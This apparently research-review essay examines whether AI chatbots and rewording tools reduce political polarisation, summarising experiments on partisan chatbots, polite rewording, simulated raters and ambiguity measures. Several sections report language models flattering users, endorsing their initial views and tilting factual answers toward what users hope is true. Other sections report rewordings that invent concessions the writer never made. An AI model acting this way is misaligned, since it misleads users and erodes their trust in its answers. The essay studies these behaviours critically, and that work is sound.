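Kim and colleagues came close to doing this with 1,983 people. Each participant picked a political issue and stated a view. The chatbot then claimed to belong to the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing member of their own party, those who talked to an agreeing opponent showed the 4.27-point gain in warmth mentioned earlier, and those who talked to a disagreeing opponent showed a gain of 2.28 points. The smaller gain disappeared when the researchers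 looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Civil conversation with the other side may therefore help a little, but it seems to help more when the opponent unexpectedly agrees.

People who met an agreeable opponent also thought the other party's supporters were closer to their own view than people in the comparison group did, by 11.3 points on a 100-point scale. Their own views hardly changed.

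It is unclear whether this corrects a false belief, because the chatbot agreed with participants whatever they thought. A Democrat with an unusually left-wing view on guns would have met a chatbot Republican who shared it, and so learned little about real Republicans. Americans usually overestimate the distance between the parties, so making the parties seem closer probably makes many people's beliefs more accurate, but some will end up underestimating the distance. The experiment measured how far beliefs moved but did not compare them with what the other party's supporters really thought, whereas Lira Luttges and colleagues had real answers to compare with.

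The method may also be hard to use outside an experiment. People were most satisfied when a chatbot from their own party agreed with them. In every other condition, they also said they were less willing to discuss politics again with the group the chatbot represented. That is partly unsurprising, since the group was some participants' own party and other participants' opposing party. Still, a chatbot that people enjoy less will have trouble keeping users who are free to choose another.

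### When opinions move and feelings don't

If people disagreed with their opponents less, they might also dislike them less, so a chatbot could reduce hostility by persuading both sides to moderate their positions. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested this idea with 811 Americans, on the question of how much the United States should support Ukraine.

Participants chose a position from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter treated option 4, keeping support at its current level, as the moderate answer and left out anyone who had chosen it. Half of the rest had a six-minute conversation with a chatbot that argued for option 4, using one set of arguments for people who wanted less support and another for people who wanted more.

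About a third of them moved closer to the middle, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative narrowed from 1.86 points to 1.58, while in the control group it barely changed. Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel more confident in their existing view. That could have exaggerated the contrast, though apparently not by much, since few people in the control group became more extreme.

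People who had moderated their views said they could better understand someone who disagreed with them, but they did not like such people any more than before and were no more likely to think that they shared the same moral values.

A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with other ways of delivering the same arguments. Some participants read the arguments as a list. Others talked to a person with the opposite view, who had the list and would earn a dollar for changing the participant's mind. On a seven-point scale, people who read the list moved 0.24 points towards the middle, compared with 0.14 for those who talked to the chatbot and 0.10 for those who talked to a person. The human persuaders' effect could be due to chance, and Walter found no significant difference between the three methods in the main comparisons. Participants enjoyed the chatbot most and felt it had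 dealt with their concerns better.

The chatbot had a slight advantage on feelings this time. Participants' belief that their opponents share their moral values rose by 2.9 points out of 100 after they talked to it, but did not rise after the other treatments. But when participants then divided a dollar with somebody from the other side, all three groups gave away similar amounts, between 20 and 25 cents on average.

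In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between opinions and feelings in two larger experiments. They had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on the place of politics in schools (1,819 participants). Some people read one generic message. Others read a message tailored to their background and beliefs, had a six-turn argument with the model, or answered its counselling-style questions, which encourage people to find their own reasons to change.

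Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the argument, and the counselling style was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points between methods, so any advantage from tailoring or conversation is probably small.

Argyle and colleagues also asked participants whether people who disagree with them are reasonable and deserve respect. The answers mostly did not improve, except after the two sets of interactive conversations about schools, and in many of those the model had argued for tolerance of different views. People seem to become more tolerant when a text is about tolerance, rather than as a by-product of changing their minds about something else.

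If one message works about as well as thousands of personalized ones, both sides can read it and object to it before anyone sends it, whereas nobody can inspect thousands of private conversations. The role-play about refugees suggests that interaction is worth the effort when it gives people an experience, but less so when it only delivers arguments.

### What remains after a week or a month

Most of these experiments measured feelings within minutes. The table shows what happened where researchers went back to the same people later.

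| Treatment | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 77 earlier treatments | 5.4 points less animosity | About a quarter left after one week, almost nothing after two |
| Chatbot posing as a typical Republican | 9.75 points more warmth | 1.03 points after one week, which could be chance |
| Chatbot posing as an opponent who agrees | 4.27 points more warmth | No detectable difference after at least four weeks |
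| Chatbot arguing for the current level of aid to Ukraine | Opinions 0.39 points nearer the middle of a seven-point scale | Still nearer the middle after one month |

The figures for the Republican chatbot come from a study of 1,104 Democrats by Lira Luttges and colleagues. The effect, measured as Cohen's d, shrank from 0.46 to 0.05. The researchers checked in several ways whether any of it remained, and a method that compares people's ranks instead of their raw scores suggests that about a fifth did. In an exploratory analysis that pooled this study with a follow-up to the Space Invaders experiment, the remaining effect was larger among the more extreme half of partisans (d = 0.26), who are the people one would most like to reach. However, the planned test for a difference between moderate and extreme partisans found none.

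The refugee experiments have a similar weakness. The largest effects came from comparing people's answers before and after a conversation. In the study with a two-week follow-up, Bashardoust and colleagues found weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

Changes of opinion can fade, as changes of feeling can, but some last. Jeboda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was undiminished two months later. In the follow-up by Kim and colleagues, however, people no longer thought that the other party was closer to their own views. The only effect that lasted was that people who had met a dissenter from their own party still felt further from that party on the issue.

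Beliefs about opponents may be unusually hard to change permanently because the news and social media supply fresh examples of bad behaviour every day, while people rarely get daily reminders of their old reasons for a policy view, such as favouring more aid to Ukraine. Some of the warmth may also have come from whom participants were picturing, rather than from a real change in attitude. Someone who has just spent five minutes with a courteous Republican probably has that person in mind when giving a rating, but a week later is thinking of politicians again. Kim and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate real changes from momentary reactions, and treat their immediate results as an upper limit on any lasting effect.

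Repetition might help, and Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that a chatbot is always available for another conversation. But the evidence from older treatments is discouraging. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood gave people several treatments at once in an experiment with 3,500 participants, and tested repeated treatments in another with more than 5,000. The title of Dartmouth's summary indicates that they found no easy fix. Chatbots could still do better because they can say something new each time, but that is uncertain.

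A short-lived effect could still be useful if people act on it while it lasts. Lira Luttges and colleagues had 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talk for five minutes with either a chatbot from the other party about immigration or a chatbot about cats and dogs. Participants then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and thinking about death for three minutes. The conversation was chosen by 67 per cent of those who had talked about immigration and 61 per cent of the others. Because the alternative was unpleasant, choosing the conversation is only weak evidence of willingness to talk, but participants did have to go through with their choice.

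The topic they discuss next probably matters. Lira Luttges and colleagues describe an experiment by Santoro and Broockman in which Democrats and Republicans talked to each other directly. Pairs who described their perfect day became less hostile, while pairs who debated their disagreements did not, and even the improvement from the pleasant conversations had disappeared three months later. A chatbot that persuades someone to meet an opponent might therefore do more good if it also suggested talking about something other than immigration.

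## Rewording political messages to be more polite

People who need to settle a dispute can't always talk about something else, such as their perfect day. A language model can instead reword their messages to be more polite while keeping the subject and their position the same. This is unifying in a modest sense, because the other side should find the messages easier to listen to, though nobody has to change their position.

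### One reply reworded eight ways

Suppose someone writes online that every gun sale should require a background check, because too many guns reach dangerous people. Another person replies, "Nonsense. Criminals don't fill in forms, so you'd only be hassling honest owners." The table rewords this invented reply using techniques that researchers have given language models.

| Technique | Reworded reply |
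|---|---|
| Politeness | I don't think that would work. Criminals don't fill in forms, so checks would mostly burden honest owners. |
| Restatement | You want checks on every sale so that fewer guns reach dangerous people. But criminals don't fill in forms, so checks would only burden honest owners. |
| Validation | I can see you care a lot about people's safety. I disagree about checks, because criminals don't fill in forms and honest owners do. |
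| Hedging | Checks might not stop many criminals, who perhaps wouldn't fill in the forms, and they could burden honest owners. |
| Question | Are you suggesting checks on private sales too? Criminals don't fill in forms, so I think they'd only burden honest owners. |
| Common ground | We both want to keep guns away from criminals. But criminals don't fill in forms, so checks would only burden honest owners. |
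| Gratitude | Thank you for explaining your view. I still think checks would only burden honest owners, since criminals don't fill in forms. |
| Partial agreement | I agree that too many guns reach dangerous people, but criminals don't fill in forms, so checks would only burden honest owners. |

All eight versions still object to background checks, but some change the meaning as well as the tone. Hedging weakens the claim, and the versions with common ground and partial agreement commit the writer to views that weren't in the original reply. The writer may well want to keep guns away from criminals, but that is a guess. An invented concession easily makes a reply sound reasonable, and a writer in a hurry might not notice it before sending.

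### Conversations about gun policy

The best-known test of rewording dates from October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3. At every other turn, the assistant offered three rewordings of the message that person was about to send. One restated the partner's point, one validated it and one was simply more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep their own words.

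People accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time. The accepted versions contained more acknowledgement and hedging than the originals, while the range of topics stayed the same.

The chat partners of people using the assistant benefited most. In chats long enough for at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points better than people in comparable chats without an assistant. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect and listen to people who disagree with them about guns. This gain was about 6 points in chats that reached all four planned suggestions. The people using the assistant showed a similar gain in reciprocity but did not clearly find the conversation better.

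Views on gun laws shifted slightly in chats with and without the assistant, and the assistant did not increase the shift. In the 2025 experiments by some of the same researchers, participants' opinions changed but their respect for opponents mostly stayed the same.

The better ratings of the conversation are weak evidence that participants understood each other better. The questionnaire asked people whether they felt heard and understood, and the assistant had supplied messages telling them that they were. Nobody measured whether the sender understood them any better. The gain in reciprocity is more informative because it concerns opponents in general. But the largest figure comes from people who had a full-length chat, and only 44 per cent of participants did. When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that any of the effects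 had lasted.

### Which changes readers notice

Later studies have mostly tested the wording on readers. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan, 2024) used GPT-4 to reword Reddit replies to signal receptiveness, meaning a willingness to engage with the other person's view while still disagreeing. The rewording used six techniques: hedging, acknowledgement, elaboration (which covers questions and restatement), common ground, gratitude and agreement. American raters then compared reworded versions of 75 replies with the originals on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores meant the new version seemed more receptive.

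The techniques averaged between 1.54 and 1.71, and all of them beat both a plain paraphrase and a prompt that only asked for receptiveness. Replies that were more toxic improved more, although the researchers excluded the most toxic ones as too hard to reword without changing their meaning. The rewording was least effective at hiding a low opinion of people on the other side.

An automated check found that fewer than 3 per cent of the reworded replies contradicted the original. This suggests that little meaning was lost, but Kambhatla and colleagues point out that the check does not detect anything the model added. It would therefore miss an invented concession. The raters were also bystanders, who may appreciate a courteous disagreement more easily than the person under attack would.

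Replacing harsh words with milder ones may have little effect. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, showed 176 Republicans ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. Each headline appeared either as published or with its charged words replaced. For example, Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism". The replacements did not detectably change how much readers trusted a headline or how open they were to the view it expressed.

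In a second experiment, the model could rewrite whole sentences in a style meant to suit conservatives. Conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines more and were more willing to engage with them, and liberals did not react against the change. But the rewritten versions make weaker claims. One example in the prompt turned "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" into "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". The new sentence drops the warning that readers are in danger and reports an accusation instead of making one. These weaker claims may partly explain why conservatives accepted the headlines more readily.

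Feroz and Kunst also ran the first experiment on simulated Republicans, using six OpenAI models. The word swaps that had no effect on real readers changed the responses of every model. A developer who tested a rewording tool only on simulated readers would have concluded that it worked.

Rewording may also remove qualities that readers value. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), participants rated replies that challenged hateful posts as more effective but less authentic when they were AI-assisted. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) found that AI tools made comments longer in a simulated online discussion, but none improved users' perceptions compared with having no AI.

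### Rewriting a post instead of deleting it

An assistant can only help people who want it, and few seem to ask for help rewording their posts. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) searched 544,445 ChatGPT conversations for requests to alter an existing social media post and found only 53, though its keyword search will have missed people who pasted in a post without saying what it was.

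Persuading people to write less toxic comments looks no easier. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven Reddit communities on an experiment with 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments. Conversations with a chatbot did not significantly change their behaviour over the following month.

A platform could instead reword toxic posts itself. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, compared this with the usual remedy, deletion, using 5 million political tweets by Americans. They converted each tweet into 768 numbers representing its meaning, then measured how much the whole collection changed when they deleted or reworded the toxic tweets. If each tweet had only one number, the measure would be:

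distance = (m₁ − m₂)² ÷ 8v + ½ ln[ v ÷ √(v₁ × v₂) ]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after the change, v₁ and v₂ are the variances (a measure of spread), and v is the average of the two variances. The first term measures the shift in what people are talking about on average, and the second measures the change in variety. The distance is zero if neither changes.

Deleting tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1 removed about 3 per cent of them. This distorted the collection as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which removed about 6 per cent of tweets. Deleting tweets at random, whatever their topic, made almost no difference. About 96 per cent of the distortion came from a change in the collection's spread, because deleting toxic tweets removed many of the more unusual ones. Discussions of racism and Black Lives Matter were among those that lost the most.

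GPT-4o mini then reworded the tweets that scored above 0.5. Their average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and rewording them changed the collection less than deleting them did. This advantage was smallest for the most toxic tweets, since rewording can preserve little of a tweet that is only an insult.

This is good evidence that rewording a message preserves more of it than deletion does, which is a low bar, but weaker evidence that rewording preserves what people meant. The reworded tweets had an average similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 would mean identical. Yet one tweet accused the Prophet Muhammad of specific crimes, and its replacement kept the topic but dropped the claim, saying that he "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones". Another tweet mocked the Holocaust by thanking the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality". The model changed an obscenity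 about Jews to "I have strong feelings about this topic" but left the mockery in place.

Writers in the gun experiment also had a choice that this scheme would take away. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that users may find automatic rewriting intrusive or manipulative. Readers would also have reason to object, because they could no longer tell a polite opponent from a rude one whose post a platform had reworded.

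### Less hostile and further apart

Politeness and agreement came apart in the Reddit study by Wang and colleagues, where hostility fell after ChatGPT's release but each side's language became slightly more partisan. Nobody had assigned ChatGPT to some users and withheld it from others, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22)

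"Before" means September to November and "after" means December to February. Subtracting the earlier year's change should remove the usual change from autumn to winter. Suppose liberal-leaning authors' average score went from −0.020 to −0.021 around the release, but from −0.020 to −0.018 a year earlier. The estimated effect would be −0.001 − 0.002 = −0.003, the size Wang and colleagues found. In this invented example, most of the estimated effect comes from the earlier year's change.

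Other events in late 2022, including the midterm elections, could also explain the polarisation. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and found no polarisation at those dates. These tests can't rule out the effects of events after the release, such as the criminal referral of Donald Trump that December.

The way the study labelled its authors may be a more serious problem. It classed people as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their average score from June to November 2021, which includes the "before" months of the comparison year. An author with no real leaning might happen to use a few Democratic phrases that autumn. The study would label them liberal, and by winter their score would drift back to the middle. Liberals therefore seem to become less liberal in the comparison year. This drift doesn't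 occur in 2022–23, because both halves of that year fall outside the labelling period. Subtracting the comparison year's change from the 2022–23 change then makes liberals seem to become more liberal after ChatGPT's release, even if nothing has changed. Conservatives seem to become more conservative for the same reason.

This error would be largest among people who rarely comment, since one or two comments can decide their label. Wang and colleagues found an effect about four times as large among less active authors, though they attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT. The error would also produce a sudden change at the end of November, as they observed, and their tests with earlier dates might not detect it. Labelling authors only by their comments from June to August 2021 would avoid the problem. Until someone does that, the rise in ideological polarisation is doubtful.

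The fall in hostility does not depend on these labels in the same way, but the "before" months of 2022 covered an election campaign, and people may have calmed down when it ended. Comments that appeared to be written by humans also became less hostile. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite machine-assisted comments set an example for everyone else, but the end of the campaign would also explain this.

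*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) provides better evidence that tone can change independently of position. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. A model wrote a version from the person's numerical rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

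When they used AI, the same writers seemed 4.5 points friendlier on a 100-point scale and 3.7 points less angry, but also 4.5 points more extreme. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics look more extreme, yet they edited the model's text only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time.

The models were giving ordinary writing help and were not told to be polite. Readers' impressions changed about half as much on average when the models rewrote a finished paragraph as when they wrote one from a rating alone, so rewording is safer than ghostwriting. The models' text may also seem more extreme partly because it is clearer, since readers can't tell from a muddled paragraph how strongly someone feels.

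The distortion was hard to remove. In a later study, instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the increase in apparent extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several drafts and using reward models to pick the one closest to the writer's stance reduced it to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI text to their own in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9. Röttger and colleagues think this is because writers like text that sounds confident and clear, and the selected drafts sounded less so.

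### Models that affirm the view they are given

Wang and colleagues attribute the drift on Reddit to models echoing the post they are answering. When users seemed to have had a model's help, their replies to opponents were more moderate than their usual comments, but their replies to allies were more partisan, and the increase in partisanship was larger.

The study used a detector that predates ChatGPT to identify these replies, and labelled the 30 per cent of comments with the most machine-like scores as assisted, regardless of how many people used a model. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6 per cent chance of being written by a human, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. Counting partisan phrases can also make courtesy look like agreement, because someone who restates a Republican's point in the Republican's own words before rejecting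 it will score as more conservative.

Direct tests give stronger evidence that models tend to agree with people. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios for individual chatbots ranging from 1.6 to 6.2. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that newer models answering questions about personal conduct affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did.

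*AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who held different political views. The chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. The shift was strongest when the user was extreme or confrontational.

A model can validate someone's feelings without adopting their beliefs. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* found that giving nine advanced models personal information about a user generally made them more validating and deferential. It also made them more willing to challenge the user's assumptions when their role was to give advice, but they gave up their own position more often when they acted as a social peer. A person who wants a courteous reply to an opponent is therefore better off stating their own position in the prompt than pasting in the opponent's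 post and asking for an answer.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that political talk with AI is less divisive for people who already believe what they want to believe than for people who don't. The AI in their model has more information than the user, and its goals are to be accurate and to make the user feel good about the answer. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to be true.

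Suppose two voters both correctly guess that a tariff would eliminate 50,000 jobs. One supports the tariff and hopes the number is lower, while the other opposes it and hopes the number is higher. An AI that tells people what they hope to hear might say 40,000 to the supporter and 60,000 to the opponent. If they believe these answers, they will disagree about a fact they had agreed on.

Voters who expect an AI to flatter them can correct for the predictable part of the bias in its answers. They still learn less, because a flattering AI's answers also depend less on the truth. Better-informed users get less biased answers.

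The distortion is smaller when a person's beliefs already match their preferences, because the AI has less reason to pander. Its advice is then more informative and can bring people on both sides closer to the facts. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), an article about the research, Egorov says the real problem is people who are "torn between what they think is right and what they prefer to be right". He suspects these people are also the most likely to consult a chatbot.

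Wang and colleagues' Reddit study looked at what people post, while Egorov and Sonin are concerned with what people learn, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Egorov and Sonin's argument is theoretical and depends on real chatbots behaving like the one they imagine. To check this, they propose telling a chatbot what a user believes and what the user hopes is true, varying the two separately, and using the changes in its answers to work out how closely it follows the facts.

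## How to tell whether a text built common ground

A flattering answer can please a reader without bringing them any closer to an opponent. A group statement can also win approval for reasons that have little to do with common ground, which Tessler and colleagues describe as agreement on a pool of shared information that can inform later decisions. Getting from "people endorsed this text" to "it built common ground" takes four assumptions:

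- People approved of what the text says, and not only of how well it says it.
- They understood it in roughly the same way.
- The approval came from real people, or from a simulation that predicts real people well.
- If their views changed, they changed in a way that a fair and informed discussion would also have produced.

### Good writing

Language models write fluent prose, and many readers like it. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared pairs of texts and found the AI-written one easier to read about 70 per cent of the time. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), college-educated readers judged AI-written excerpts better written than human ones in 50 to 62 per cent of trials, depending on the model, although readers with advanced training in writing strongly preferred the human excerpts. A fluent group statement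 probably has a similar advantage over one that a person wrote in a hurry, though neither result concerns politics.

The simplest precaution is to ask about agreement and quality separately, as Tessler and colleagues did. They asked participants whether they personally agreed with a statement and how good its argument was, regardless of their own opinion. Compared with the human mediators' statements, the Habermas Machine's had 1.54 times the odds of a higher rating on quality and a smaller advantage, 1.36 times the odds, on agreement.

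Asking readers separate questions about agreement and quality doesn't fully distinguish the two, because people tend to think well of arguments they agree with, and good prose can make a claim easier to accept. Researchers can limit the comparison to statements with similar quality ratings, but if agreement raised those ratings, doing so will remove some real agreement along with the effect of the prose.

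Varying the writing and the content separately would be more reliable. An editor could polish the human mediator's statement and put the machine's into plainer prose, without changing the claims in either. The table gives invented agreement ratings for the four resulting versions, on a seven-point scale.

| | Plain prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator's claims | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Machine's claims | 4.8 | 5.2 |

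An ordinary experiment would compare the mediator's plain statement with the machine's polished one and find a lead of 0.6 for the machine. The other two versions show that 0.4 of that lead comes from the polish and only 0.2 from the claims. The 2022 experiment that left out some members' opinions similarly changed the content while ratings of the writing stayed about the same.

A longer questionnaire could also show whether people agree with a group statement or just find its author confident and reasonable. It could use questions like those of Röttger and colleagues, who had readers rate paragraphs on 29 qualities, including the political opinion expressed, the standard of the writing, and the writer's personality and emotions.

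People's beliefs about who or what wrote a text may also affect whether they accept it. MINT Research's *Letter in Science* (2025) summarizes a letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they misunderstood how much its results depend on design choices, such as the ranking method. Someone who thinks an algorithm is neutral may accept a statement they would question if a person had written it.

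Researchers can hide the author's identity, but readers will still guess. In the readability experiment, people tended to assume that a human had written the more readable text, so it is worth asking participants afterwards who they think wrote the statement and checking whether their guesses predict their ratings.

### Vague wording

A Democrat and a Republican might both endorse "The council should make the town centre safer while protecting local businesses" but disagree about whether to close the high street to cars. If vague wording gets approval by leaving such disagreements unsettled, a high bridging score could mean that the text says very little.

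Dong and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 with a measure of ambiguity they call DELTA. They consider a text ambiguous if people disagree about what it means in practice. For each concrete case on a list, a panel of raters judges whether the text permits it and whether the text prohibits it.

Both questions are necessary because a text may do neither. One of Dong and colleagues' examples is the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework", applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The rule doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't clearly permit it either. A rater's verdict counts as 1 if the text permits the case, 0 if it prohibits it, and 0.5 if the two answers don't settle the matter. If x is the average verdict across all the raters, then

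disagreement = 4 × x × (1 − x)

Suppose ten raters judge three cases. All ten think the text permits the first case, eight think it permits the second, and five think it permits the third. In each case, any remaining raters think the text prohibits it. The averages are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so the disagreement scores are 0, 0.64 and 1. The text's DELTA score is the average of these three scores, about 0.55. A case also scores 1 if every rater is undecided, so a platitude that nobody can apply counts as highly ambiguous.

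Human raters would need a very long time to judge dozens of cases for each of several hundred statements. Dong and colleagues therefore had language models invent the cases, typically 40 to 60, and simulate the raters, typically 30. To check this method, they asked Americans to apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real campus controversies. The human and simulated raters' rankings of the policies correlated at 0.48, only a moderate match.

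Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is worked less well. Dong and colleagues also built a set of policies in which the vague-sounding ones were easy to agree on in practice and the precise-sounding ones were not. DELTA sorted the two kinds correctly, while the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order.

### Ambiguity and support from both camps

Dong and colleagues then scored statements from four public consultations on Polis, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about energy, housing and consumption in Austria's climate assembly. In their main analysis, they found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its bridging score in any consultation. When they compared ranks instead of raw scores, the more ambiguous statements about energy had slightly less support across the two camps.

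They also examined statements that the Habermas Machine had written for its representative British sample, using only groups whose members had started on both sides of the issue. The more ambiguous a statement was, the fewer people strongly agreed with it and the more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed only modestly. Vague wording seems to have weakened supporters' enthusiasm without winning over many opponents.

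If researchers measure endorsement by counting everyone who at least slightly agrees, a person who moves from "strongly agree" to "slightly agree" doesn't change the result. Reporting the full range of answers would reveal some of the loss of strong agreement caused by vague wording.

The ambiguity scores are so imprecise that the analyses of the Polis data could have missed a real link between ambiguity and bridging. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3. If the simulated scores correlate with human ones at 0.48, and their errors are unrelated to bridging, the correlation in the data would be about 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.14. With only 63 to 133 statements per analysis, that would not be statistically significant. Dong and colleagues also had no human ambiguity scores for the Polis or Habermas Machine statements, so the measure could be less accurate there than it was for campus speech.

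Participants also wrote the Polis statements themselves, though the text was machine-translated, and no system had searched many drafts for the one with the widest appeal. A small advantage for vague wording might go unnoticed among ordinary comments but matter a great deal when a system keeps only the most widely appealing of thousands of drafts.

A text can also be clear but trivial. Nearly everyone would agree with "Factories should not poison drinking water" and apply it to most cases in the same way. It would get a low DELTA score and a high bridging score, but it wouldn't help a divided town decide anything. To catch this, evaluators must include some cases that people disagree about.

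### Bland statements in large groups

The Habermas Machine produced informative statements for small groups. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to much larger groups, where optimising for endorsement could produce short, bland texts "that say little of substance". A larger group can raise more objections, and removing a contested detail is an easy way to avoid one. They add that a summary of 1,000 opinions is hard to check, so people might not notice if it included views that nobody had expressed.

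This is a prediction. Dong and colleagues didn't test what happens to a text as the group grows, so their findings don't contradict it. The work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders gives it some support, because participants agreed more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones.

Low and colleagues had two language models score how easily a policymaker could act on each statement from Habermolt, a website where AI agents deliberate for their users. On the scale, 1 was a pure principle, 2 a direction without specifics, 3 a concrete plan with something missing, 4 a commitment ready to carry out, and 5 a drafted policy. The site's winning statements averaged 2.2 from one model and 1.5 from the other. Asking a model once for a specific statement produced scores of 3.9 and 2.9.

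The voting was not the only reason the winning statements were vague, since an ordinary request for a group statement, with no vote, scored even lower, at 1.8 and 1.4. Low and colleagues suggest that a designer could have a model make the winning text more specific. Members would then have to vote again, because they might object to the added details.

### Simulated raters

Replacing human raters with models saves time and money, and several results about common ground depend on it, including Chooi and colleagues' comparison of voting rules. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) report the most direct test of whether models choose as people do. They took 20 real choices between pairs of policy proposals from each of 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. They then gave models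 each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, and had the models choose between the same pairs.

In Chile, the models picked the same proposal as the person they were simulating between 51 and 57 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia got better results with a much simpler method. They used most of the Chileans' choices to estimate how popular each proposal was, then predicted that everyone would pick the more popular proposal in each pair. This was right for 67.9 per cent of the remaining choices, compared with 53 to 61 per cent for the models in the same test. The comparison favoured the simpler method because the models had no access to the earlier choices, but it still suggests that real votes can predict people's choices better than simulated people can.

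The models' choices also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31 per cent of choices. In Chile, one model seemed to misread the 1-to-10 left-right scale. Its simulated left and right tended to split over proposals in the opposite direction from the real Chilean left and right. Adding a note that 1 meant extreme left and 10 meant extreme right mostly corrected this, but raised agreement with the matching individuals by only about four percentage points.

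For research on common ground, the lack of variety among simulated people may be the most serious problem. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map according to their choices, so that people with similar preferences were close together. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had only 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the variance of the real people's positions.

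A simulated public with so little variety has too few dissenters. Suppose a camp's real ratings of a statement average 5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 25 per cent of the camp rates the statement below the neutral point of 4. A simulation with the same average but only 7 per cent of the real variance has a standard deviation of 0.4, and less than 1 per cent of its ratings fall below 4. A statement that a quarter of the camp dislikes then appears to have almost unanimous support.

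The simulated people had only three personal characteristics, which limited how varied they could be. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also used fairly small open models with reasoning turned off, so stronger models with richer information might do better. The Habermas Machine's reward model, for instance, takes a person's written opinion as input and was trained on real rankings.

Simulating conversation between people can add another error. Shao found that groups of models working on a logic puzzle agreed far more often than human groups, but their consensus did not indicate whether they had the right answer. About a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, whereas the models almost always did. A simulation of a public meeting might therefore overstate both how many people take part and how much they agree.

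Models are more dependable when interpreting a text. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a model and four people labelled the positions expressed in 40 statements from a deliberation. For each person, the researchers checked whether the model's label or that person's was closer to the average of the other three people's labels. The model was closer in 36 of the 160 comparisons, the person was closer in 10, and the rest were ties. A model can evidently recognise what a statement supports, but it may not be able to predict who will accept the statement.

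Replacing human judges with models doesn't remove the problem of prose quality, because their verdicts may also depend on how a text is written. Low and colleagues first used a single judge from OpenAI and found that its verdicts varied considerably depending on which company's model had written each text. They then had one model write all the new statements and added a second judge.

### DeliberationBench

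Even if real people endorse a clear statement and their views converge, they may converge on a mistake or on a view the model is biased toward. Checking for this requires a standard for a good change of mind. Picking the right answer to each political question in advance won't work, since people disagree about what those answers are.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, receives balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts with competing views, and then answers the same questions again. People who disagree about where opinion should move may still accept this process as a fair way to move it.

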